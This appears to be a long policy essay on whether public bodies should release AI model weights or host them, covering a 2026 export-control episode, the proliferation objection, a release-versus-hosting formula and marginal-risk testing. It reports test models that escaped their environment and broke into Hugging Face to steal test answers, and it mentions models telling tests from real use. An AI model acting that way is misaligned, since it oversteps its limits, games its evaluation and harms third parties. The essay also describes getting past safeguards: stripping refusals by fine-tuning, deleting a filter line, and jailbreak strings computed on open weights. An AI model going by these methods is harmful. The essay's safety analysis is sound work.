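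The government's letter cited national security but did not describe the threat. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, tested other models and found that weaker ones, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The administration blamed Anthropic, and a senior official quoted in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* objected to how the company had responded.

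On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, only customers approved by the government could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the time being (AP, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on Anthropic on June 30, after the company trained a new filter against the reported technique, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

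The immediate damage was probably modest, because customers had been using the models for only three days and could go back to older ones. The precedent caused most of the alarm. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects reactions from Britain, France, Germany and Finland, including British MP Al Carns's complaint that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5.

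The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first real use of a "kill switch" on this scale and cites two smaller precedents. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court has had no access to American digital services since the US sanctioned him. The Council also warns that running American services in French data centres would not solve the problem. A government that wants protection from such an order needs to control the weights as well as the data centre.

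### Copies for several states, or for everyone

The June order worked because one company held the weights and one government could give that company orders. Copies under several legal systems would have prevented this. Suppose that *k* institutions in different countries each run the same model, and that in any given year each has a probability *p* of cutting off a particular user. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them do so is

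*P = pᵏ*

With *p* at 10%, the chance of losing access is 10% with one holder and 0.1% with three independent ones. Governments are not fully independent, since they may share a fear or give in to the same American pressure, so the true figure for three would be somewhere in between. But most of the protection comes from the first few holders. Nolan reports that the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky has proposed that the EU pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. Such a group could also hold the weights of a jointly funded model.

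The episode also supports releasing the weights to everyone, insofar as there are people whom every holder would refuse to serve. The sanctioned French judge could presumably rely on a European copy, but every member of a Western consortium might refuse to serve users in Venezuela. For a country outside the consortium, the consortium is another foreign supplier that can cut off access.

However, if the US government was right about the danger, nobody could have withdrawn public weights. Some Europeans who want a model beyond Washington's control still want someone to be able to switch it off.

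How good the independent model has to be also matters. The law professor Sandra Wachter told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, efficient models, and questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race. The French Council disagrees and wants France and Europe to build their own frontier capability, because losing access to a model like Mythos would leave them without the best tools for cyberdefence. I think both can be right about different tasks. A housing office can summarise letters with a small model that adds little danger when released. A national cybersecurity agency may need a frontier model, but those are also the most hazardous to release publicly, and the agency can manage with a private copy.

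For now, any government that wants a fallback can download a Chinese model. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), objects that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. A government would depend on China for future versions, and Baker cites a Reuters report that China is considering limits of its own, but it could keep using the copies it already has. Hardware is the more immediate constraint, since the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Nolan quotes.

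Many customers have the more ordinary worry that a supplier will raise its prices or drop a product. They mainly need to be able to switch. Trivedi and Meysenburg recommend open standards that let people move from one model to another, and a city can require these in its contracts even if every model it uses is closed.

### Permanence

The database program MySQL shows how a public release can outlast its owner. According to Baker, the company behind MySQL sold itself to a larger one, which Oracle then bought. Some of the founders distrusted Oracle's plans, so they took the open code and set up a foundation to develop it under the name MariaDB. A separate company based on MariaDB later got into difficulties and a private equity firm bought it, but the foundation carried on.

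The rescue required both an open licence and people who knew the code well enough to continue developing it. Baker warns that such people will be scarce when a model's developers work in private and release only the result. A new owner of the files can keep the old model running but may not know how to make the next one. The licence also needs checking, because users of a downloadable model may not have a permanent right to it. Tan and colleagues note that Meta's Llama licence is explicitly revocable.

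If the aim is for a model to outlast its builder, it would be enough to deposit the weights, data and code with several national libraries or computing centres that agree to run the model if the original service closes. This would also help scientists who need to repeat an experiment on exactly the same version ten years later. However, custodians lose interest and budgets get cut, whereas thousands of private copies need no budget. A deposit could therefore come with a date for public release, by which time the model would probably be well behind the frontier.

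### Dispersal of power

The case for public weights is strongest for this purpose, because under any narrower arrangement somebody decides who gets access, and that decision is itself a form of power. In June 2026 the US government was in effect choosing which organisations could use the strongest models. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that no single country should be able to use AI to dominate the others. Holding copies in several states would help prevent that, but it would not help a newspaper or trade union that all those states wanted to keep out.

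Critics of corporate openness doubt that releasing weights disperses much power in practice. According to Trivedi and Meysenburg, David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker use "openwashing" to describe how companies improve their reputation by calling a model open while giving only limited access to it. CFG thinks Meta released some models to make its competitors' products less valuable, while keeping the most advanced ones closed. Tan and colleagues add that volunteers who write tools and tests for open models often end up helping large firms, which can use this work for free in their closed products.

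Downloads are also concentrated. Tan and colleagues report that, as of May 2025, people downloaded one of Meta's Llama models about 6 million times a month, compared with 900,000 for the non-profit Pythia and 29,000 for a version of OLMo. Baker expects that an open public model could end up like Linux, the free operating system underneath Android phones. Linux is still open, but most people use it through layers of commercial products that they can't change.

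Releasing weights spreads control over copies much more evenly than the ability to use them. A village school and a cloud company can download the same file, but only the cloud company can sell it to a million customers. None of these critics concludes that public bodies should keep weights secret. Tan and colleagues want public money for running models as well as training them, though they admit that Meta and similar companies would profit from that too. Without such money, a public body that releases a large model to disperse power may mostly be giving the companies it hoped to weaken a free product to sell.

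The table gives the least access that would serve each purpose, assuming that the public body really does grant it.

| Purpose | Least access that suffices | What is lost by giving less than public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency about behaviour | Structured access without filters, for auditors the operator doesn't choose | Audits by people nobody thought to appoint |
| Transparency about causes | Public logs, data descriptions and decisions, with saved copies for auditors | Outsiders' own checks of the records against the model |
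| Accountability | Hosted access through a body with a legal duty to respond and repair | A check on the body itself if its auditors fail |
| Independent research | Structured access to the model's internals, including permission to alter them | Unplanned work by people without credentials |
| Local languages | Fine-tuning on the operator's machines | Methods and languages the operator neglects, and the right to take the result elsewhere |
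| Private data | A copy inside the institution, under contract | Use by small institutions that can't get a contract |
| Independence from suppliers | Copies and computers under several legal systems, or just the ability to switch if the worry is price | Access for users whom every holder refuses |
| Permanence | Deposits with several custodians, under an irrevocable licence | Survival if all the custodians give up |
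| Dispersal of power | Public weights, with public computing for those who have none | Most of the purpose, since someone still decides who gets access |

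## Weighing the objection that release cannot be undone

The strongest reasons for releasing a public model's weights are permanence and the dispersal of power. Both depend on nobody being able to take the model back, so that a city, for example, can keep its copy through a change of government. The proliferation objection depends on the same fact, because a criminal gang can also keep its copy after the law changes.

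Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, gave an early and thorough statement of the objection. They thought that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks, but that it was prudent to assume the next generation could. Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. The model can give real help to someone who wants to cause serious harm.
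2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
3. Nobody else can see what people do with their copies.
4. The copies are permanent, so nobody can withdraw the model once the harm becomes clear.

The objection would be much weaker if safeguards survived tampering, because permanent copies would then matter less. It would also be much weaker if someone could see the misuse, because the police could pursue the user even though the file remained, or if builders could recall a model, because they could release it as an experiment and stop when something went wrong. The objection also assumes that hosting the same model would be safer, which several replies dispute.

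Seger and colleagues wrote that some dangerous models should not be released, "at least not initially". They allowed for later release because society might by then have built defences that make it safe.

By 2026 supporters of the objection could cite measurements of how quickly open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute accepts that open weights bring real benefits and limits the objection to models with dangerous capabilities, arguing that their release creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The institute adds that when a closed model gains a new hacking skill, defenders have some months to prepare before an open-weight model offers the same skill without safeguards. On the institute's tests, that interval was 6 to 10 months through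 most of 2025 and had shrunk to between 4 and 7 months by mid-2026.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service and promised to release the weights by July 27. K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of building web pages, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But Lawfare quotes Moonshot AI as saying that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models."

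Four days after the launch, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the US government might ban leading Chinese models. Officials had considered several measures the year before, including putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. They had also considered making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who wanted less regulation had blocked these plans, but some of those colleagues had since left. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

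Twenty-five companies and organisations published NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions, on July 24. Axios says NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led it, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it and counts 235 signatories by early August. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that closed models can be breached too. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

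Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. On Monday, July 27, the day the weights of K3 came out, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He opposes a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that banning American businesses from using them would not prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asks instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one), and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, both open and closed. He admits that the testing would have to include China to be effective, and thinks China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

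Most of the participants had money at stake. Nvidia sells processors for running models, Microsoft rents out the machines, and other signatories, such as Meta and Mistral, publish open-weight models. Moonshot AI had a practical reason to let others host K3, because it was short of computing capacity. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the shortage led the company to stop taking new subscriptions three days after the launch.

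Anthropic sells hosted access, and Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, though he says this has never been his goal. An unnamed source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies bring the administration an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that Google and OpenAI depend on the same closed business model as Anthropic. Signing the letter did not oblige either company to release anything. OpenAI signed it although its head of strategic futures, Dean W. Ball, wrote on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

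Both camps oppose a ban and accept that nobody can reverse a release, but they disagree about who has to prove what. Amodei wants tests before release to show whether a model is dangerous, while the signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm is sensible for cars or toys, because a government can order a recall after the first injuries, but with released weights, the first injuries can only inform the decision about the next model.

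American policy has not followed Amodei's proposal so far. In August the White House drew up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models. Fortune (2026) noted that this leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

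By late November the US government had not restricted any Chinese AI company. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes a milder plan that would require American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. An American public body wanting the government to test its open-weight model would currently have to arrange the test itself.

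### How dangerous open-weight models are

The day before the open letter appeared, the British government's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had K3 attack a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

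In a second test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The two bodies conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directs it and gives it a way in. Many clinics and town halls probably have such systems. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, whose testers ran their own copy of the model, found K3 particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack.

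The strongest open-weight models already had some dangerous capability in July, and Moonshot AI has since released a better model. We can learn little from this about a typical public model. OpenEuroLLM's Prelude 9B is far smaller, and a builder would need a specific reason, such as training on hazardous biological data, to suspect that it adds much danger. We won't know whether a future EUROPA model would add much danger until someone tests it.

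### The break-in at Hugging Face

The ability to find flaws also helps the people who have to fix them. An incident in July 2026 gave the open letter's signatories an unusually good example of this.

Early that month, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. It uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted AI to help them reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading hosted models. But the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

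The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. It helped them do in hours what usually takes days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log left the company.

The attacker was a group of closed models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed five days later that it had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, with their refusals reduced. The models broke out of the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to steal them.

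The Hugging Face episode is good evidence that a defender may need a model that no provider can block, but weaker evidence for releasing weights to everyone. Hugging Face needed one copy, or a hosted account that allowed security work, and OpenAI later admitted the company to its programme for trusted defenders. Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, and says the episode is no argument against safety measures on hosted models. But approved access helps only those who applied in time. A small company usually does not expect to be attacked, so it may not have applied, but it could download public weights on the night of the attack.

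Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had reported in June that users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. The same release helped a defender and drew interest from criminals within about a month, and nobody has measured which side gained more.

The aftermath also shows the value of controlling the weights. OpenAI could examine its own records, identify the models and cut off access to the unreleased one. If the models had been downloaded copies, Hugging Face might never have learned where the attack came from. But outsiders depended on OpenAI for this information. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's short list.

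### Attack and defence in computer security and biology

Whether a release helps attackers or defenders more depends on the field. Seger and colleagues judge this using five questions from the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. The table applies those questions to a model that is equally good at computer security and biology.

| Question | Computer security | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Could people get the knowledge without the release? | Often, since software flaws are fairly easy to find | Partly, from published research |
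| Can they put it to use? | Yes, with a computer | Only with materials, equipment and practical skill |
| How many people can work on defences? | Anyone who maintains software | Mainly specialists |
| Is there a complete fix? | Usually, a patch | Sometimes, after long development of a vaccine or drug |
| How hard is it to spread the fix? | Automatic updates reach many machines, but neglected ones stay open | Someone has to manufacture it and give it to millions of people |

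In computer security, a company can use the model to find a flaw in its own program before criminals do and send every customer a fix overnight. The fix permanently removes the flaw from every machine that installs it. Defenders do less well where repairs are slow. If a public body releases a strong hacking model, a criminal can use it the same day, but a hospital may need weeks to test a patch on the machines that run its scanners. Giving defenders early access would help more than releasing the model to everyone at once.

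Amodei fears that biology will strongly favour the attacker. He argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas defence takes years even in the best case. People cannot be protected by automatic updates, as software can. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines, as an example of how long defence takes.

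The practical obstacles are also greater in biology, because someone with a model's instructions must still grow the virus, and a beginner can fail at many points. This makes an attack less likely but hardly reduces the damage if one succeeds. Amodei presents the imbalance as a concern that tests should settle, and nobody has proved it. But the signatories' argument about defenders covers only cybersecurity, so it gives a public body little reason to release a model with hazardous biological skills.

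Large-scale misuse may take many runs of a model, and the cost of computing might deter some attackers. But Seger and colleagues point out that a few answers could sometimes be enough, such as when an attacker needs only one critical flaw to disrupt infrastructure. Open-weight models can also make longer attacks cheaper. UK AISI estimated that a full attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model did not get as far.

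### Removed safeguards and unseen use

Removing a released model's safeguards can take very little work. Seger and colleagues note that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting a single line of code. Casper reports in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that a search on Hugging Face finds some 7,000 models deliberately altered to have no safeguards. Developers are working on safeguards that are harder to train away. K3's safeguards never stopped the government testers from using it to attack, so the testers did not need to remove them.

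A release can also weaken safeguards on other people's models. In 2023, researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to calculate strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Developers of closed models have had time to respond since then, but a builder that considers only misuse of its own model will miss this kind of harm.

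Safeguards on hosted models also fail, as they did on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, but Anthropic could apply a new filter to every user within weeks. No one could do that for a model already copied to thousands of private machines.

The worst documented harm from unmonitored use is the generation of sexual images of children. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, which found that offenders prefer open-source models because they can run them offline. No operator is there to notice the requests or report them to the police. Models don't have to be near the frontier to produce these images, so a public body should take the objection more seriously when releasing a small image generator than when releasing a much larger model for translating laws.

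Other misuse leaves traces outside the user's computer. A hacking victim has logs, and someone who rents processors to run a large model has an account with the company that owns them. Investigators can sometimes use these records to identify the attacker, but only after the attack, while the operator of a hosted model may be able to stop it at the planning stage.

### Permanent copies and stolen ones

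Hardly anyone disputes that copies of released weights are permanent. People sometimes reply that old copies matter less over time, as better models appear and defenders fix the flaws an old model can find. This is probably true of most hacking skills, but it may be false of a recipe for a weapon, which will work as well in ten years as it does today.

A released model can also become more capable. Seger and colleagues give the example of AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pursue a goal over many steps instead of answering one prompt at a time. A builder that tests a model on release day can test it only with the tools available at the time. If the builder later publishes a safer version, the people it most wants to reach have good reason to ignore it, because the update would remove the abilities they want.

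A more serious reply is that withholding weights may not keep them secret. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had leaked them to the public. Seger and colleagues expected such leaks to be frequent because the files are fairly small and easy to share without trace. Giving a hospital or a foreign computing centre its own copy under contract would be the same kind of arrangement as Meta's.

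Theft doesn't always have the same result as release. A spy agency that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, which is harmful in a different way, while a leak on a file-sharing site makes it available to everyone. A builder that withholds weights may avoid both, depending on how good its security is, so a university that cannot protect the files has less to gain by withholding them. A government that chooses hosted access should budget for guarding the weights.

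### Rival releases and concentrated control

Rivals may release a similar model whatever the public body does. If they already have, withholding the public body's model prevents very little harm, because an attacker can download a rival's.

The argument is much weaker when the rival's release is only a prediction. Suppose three laboratories each finish a dangerous model in the same month. Each expects the other two to release theirs and concludes that its own release will make no difference. All three then release, and each says truthfully afterwards that the harm would have happened without it. If one had asked the others to wait, there might have been no release. A public body should therefore count models that people can already download, and give much less weight to ones that somebody may publish next year.

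Concentrated control of AI is a danger to weigh against the risks of release. The open letter's signatories worry about a few companies controlling the best AI, and Amodei's own greatest fear is an authoritarian government with models stronger than anyone else's. Delay can also do permanent damage, because if public bodies withhold their models for years, companies may become so entrenched in schools and hospitals that a later release changes nothing.

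A hosted public service reduces dependence on those companies, though it leaves power with the government that runs it. The fair comparison is therefore between public weights and a well-run public service. The difference may be large in a country with weak courts and a weak press.

As with the capstone model, a release tends to bring both the most benefit and the most danger when no comparable open-weight model exists.

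### A formula for releasing or hosting

Releasing the weights gives up the option of withdrawing the model later. A builder can put a rough price on that option. It should release the weights rather than host the model if

*B > p × r × m × H*

- *B* is the extra benefit of openness over hosting, and leaves out whatever a hosted service would provide anyway.
- *p* is the chance that someone will find serious misuse.
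- *r* is the share of the harm that withdrawing a hosted model would avert.
- *m* is the share of that harm attributable to this release, because attackers could not have used another model instead.
- *H* is the total harm if the misuse happens.

All the figures below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Invented case | *p* | *r* | *m* | *H* | Benefit needed to justify release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
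| No comparable model is public | 2% | 0.8 | 1 | €10 billion | €160 million |
| Comparable models are already public | 2% | 0.8 | 0.1 | €10 billion | €16 million |
| As in the top row, with a one-in-four chance that hosted weights leak first | 2% | 0.6 | 1 | €10 billion | €120 million |
| A rarer but much larger disaster | 0.1% | 0.8 | 1 | €1 trillion | €800 million |

Suppose a national model would bring €500 million of benefits with public weights and €450 million as a hosted service, so that openness adds €50 million. The government should release the weights if comparable models are already public and host the model if none are. The two options break even when *m* is about 0.31. The possibility of a leak lowers the threshold for release by a quarter, but this would not change the decision here.

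The formula compares releasing the model now with never releasing it, and so leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose openness is worth €200 million over five years, or €40 million a year, and no comparable model is public. Immediate release then beats permanent hosting by 200 − 160 = €40 million. But suppose that half of any serious misuse would come to light in a first year of hosting. If the builder hosts for that year and then releases only if nothing has gone wrong, it loses a year's benefit but avoids half the expected harm. The result is

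*0.99 × 160 − 80 ≈ €78 million*

or nearly twice the gain from immediate release. With *m* at 0.1, immediate release is better, at €184 million against about €150 million. Waiting can be worth even more than this suggests if other developers release similar models during the year, because *m* then falls for reasons that have nothing to do with the builder. It is worth less if hosted safeguards hide the misuse that would follow a release.

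The formula also undervalues hosting, because it counts only the harm that withdrawal averts, and a hosted service blocks some misuse before anyone finds a pattern. It has no separate term for what defenders like Hugging Face gain from open weights, so the builder would have to estimate those gains and add them to *B*. It treats a 2% chance of losing €10 billion as equal to a certain loss of €200 million, though a government may reasonably pay more than €200 million to avoid that risk of disaster. When the harm is a pandemic, most of *H* is deaths, and people disagree about how, or whether, to express those in euros.

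The people who benefit from a release may not be the people it puts at risk. A ministry could gain €50 million from openness while most of the expected harm fell on hospitals abroad, which had no say in the release. If the ministry counts only harm at home, its *H* will be too small.

Finally, nobody knows *p* precisely, so a builder that wants to release can always find a reason to choose 1% instead of 4%. It has less room to adjust *m*, because outsiders can check its estimate by comparing the new model with those already available.

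## Measuring the risk a release would add

To use the formula for releasing or hosting, a builder has to estimate marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond that from models and tools already available. This takes five steps:

1. Name the harm and the people who could cause it.
2. Tamper with the model and test it at its most dangerous.
3. Measure uplift, or how much better people do at the harmful task with the model than without it.
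4. Compare the model with what those people can already get.
5. Add the result to the risk from earlier releases.

### The 2024 framework

Much of this procedure comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which tried to settle a dispute about evidence. By early 2024, some researchers had shown that open language models could give accurate information about viruses and bacteria that cause pandemics, and others had replied that anyone could find the same information online. The paper argued that the two sides were analysing different parts of the problem, and proposed a fixed list of steps for analysing each kind of misuse. The analyst names the threat, describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models, gives evidence of what open models add, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions.

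They checked seven published studies, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, against this list and judged six incomplete. One of the six was Seger and colleagues' account of cyberattacks, which they found gave no evidence of marginal risk. They added that an incomplete study may still be right.

They also worked through two examples. For software that searches for security flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged it to be considerable, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, and people had already been harmed.

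The conclusion about security flaws is out of date. It relied on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence, but two years later Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network. The list itself is still in use. In January 2025 the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness, and developers now cite marginal risk when they release weights. But Kapoor and colleagues had warned that their framework was not a complete guide to release decisions. It does not weigh risks against benefits or account for what is lost by withholding a model, and it cannot cover harms that nobody has thought of.

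### Naming the harm and the actor

The claim that a model could help with biological weapons is too vague to test. A beginner who has never worked in a laboratory needs different help from a state weapons programme, so a model might help one but not the other. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) finds that developers often don't specify the attacker, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare. It recommends that they record six things before testing: the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly register their plans before a trial so that they can't redefine success afterwards.

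Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) use a simpler scale with four tiers of actor in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. The last column of the table adds a test that would suit each tier.

| Tier | What they can do with released weights | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with standard software and published tricks for getting round safeguards | The released model, with those tricks |
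| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the model on a single machine | Cheap fine-tuning with public tools |
| Professional teams | Retrain the whole model and build software agents around it | Full fine-tuning, with tools attached |
| Well-resourced actors | Use expertise, private data and computing comparable to the developer's | The developer's own best effort |

Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download. The tiers below the top two therefore matter too, even though most people cannot retrain a large model.

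Hardware is a more lasting barrier. Inkling, an open-weight model released in July 2026, needs at least eight Nvidia H200 processors (about $256,000 worth) or four newer ones, even in its compressed form. An attacker could rent the processors instead of buying them, but that might leave incriminating records.

A public body can usually infer from a model's purpose which harms to test for. A builder that trains a model on virology papers should test for biological risks first, and one that releases an image generator should test whether the generator can produce sexual images of children.

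### OpenAI's worst-case study

An ordinary safety test sends harmful requests to a model and counts how many it refuses. For released weights, this mostly measures a tendency to refuse that an attacker can remove. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues introduced a harsher test, malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They played an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, and tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as possible in biology and computer security.

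The researchers used reinforcement learning, which has a model try many answers and strengthens whatever earns a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they trained it further on specialist questions while it used a web browser. For computer security, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and kept a harder set for the final test.

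The biology training worked, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The model scored one point above o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below o3 on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above an open-weight DeepSeek model. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

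The security training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and no version could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve three-quarters of the hardest puzzles. An attacker searching for flaws in private could make that many attempts, but on a live system the failures would probably expose the attacker.

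OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used these results. OpenAI first asked whether tampering could raise the model to its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving a beginner real help towards making a known biological threat. An internal review group concluded that it could not. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models, and found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, and OpenAI released the weights.

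The study is persuasive because OpenAI used better training methods than almost any attacker would have. It also compared its tampered model with untampered rivals, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous. But the company was judging its own product, the training data were limited and the tools were simple. A later attacker with better tools might get more capability from the same weights.

The comparison with o3 is more debatable. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 with its refusals removed, reasoning that a patient attacker could get around them anyway. If o3's safeguards actually stopped most attackers, releasing an open-weight model nearly as capable would give those attackers abilities they couldn't get from o3, and comparing the two models' scores would understate the added risk. Comparison with other open-weight models avoids this problem.

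### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

A smaller developer can share the testing with outsiders. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three ways the American company tested its Inkling model before release. Its own staff tested for a wide range of harms, including in 17 languages and with pictures and sound. Four outside organisations with early access each tested a different subject: general misuse (Scale AI), conversations with vulnerable people (Handshake AI), weapons and hacking (FAR.AI), and deception and sabotage (Apollo Research). The company also fine-tuned versions of Inkling to find out what the model could do without its refusals.

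It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open-weight models. It did not treat equal or lower capability as enough to show this, so it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or its ease of use, would make existing dangers easier to exploit.

The general scores in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) support this conclusion. On a test of practical computer work, Inkling scored 63.8%, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that was already public, scored 82.7%. But the card gives no scores for weapons or hacking, and its safety scores measure how the model handles harmful requests with its refusals intact. On one such test, Inkling scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36%. These scores are useful to a company building a chatbot, but they have little bearing on the risk from an attacker who will remove the refusals.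 The card also has no audio scores for other open-weight models, so outsiders cannot check how Inkling compares on audio, one of its more unusual features.

A public body could do better fairly easily by publishing the worst-case scores alongside those of the comparison models. Scores reveal much less than the test questions or the training method, which it can keep private. It could also use outside testers, as Thinking Machines did, which makes sense for a university consortium that lacks expertise in weapons.

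Even in thorough tests, a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help moderately resourced state programmes with weapons of mass destruction. Tse and colleagues write that the strongest models are getting better at distinguishing tests from real use.

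### Measuring uplift in the laboratory

A model can answer difficult biology questions and still be little help to someone doing laboratory work. The most direct way to test whether it helps is a randomised trial, which assigns people at random to work with or without the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. All could search the web, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Nobody taught them the procedures, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

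Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) finished the three central tasks. The models may still have helped with parts of the work. At growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

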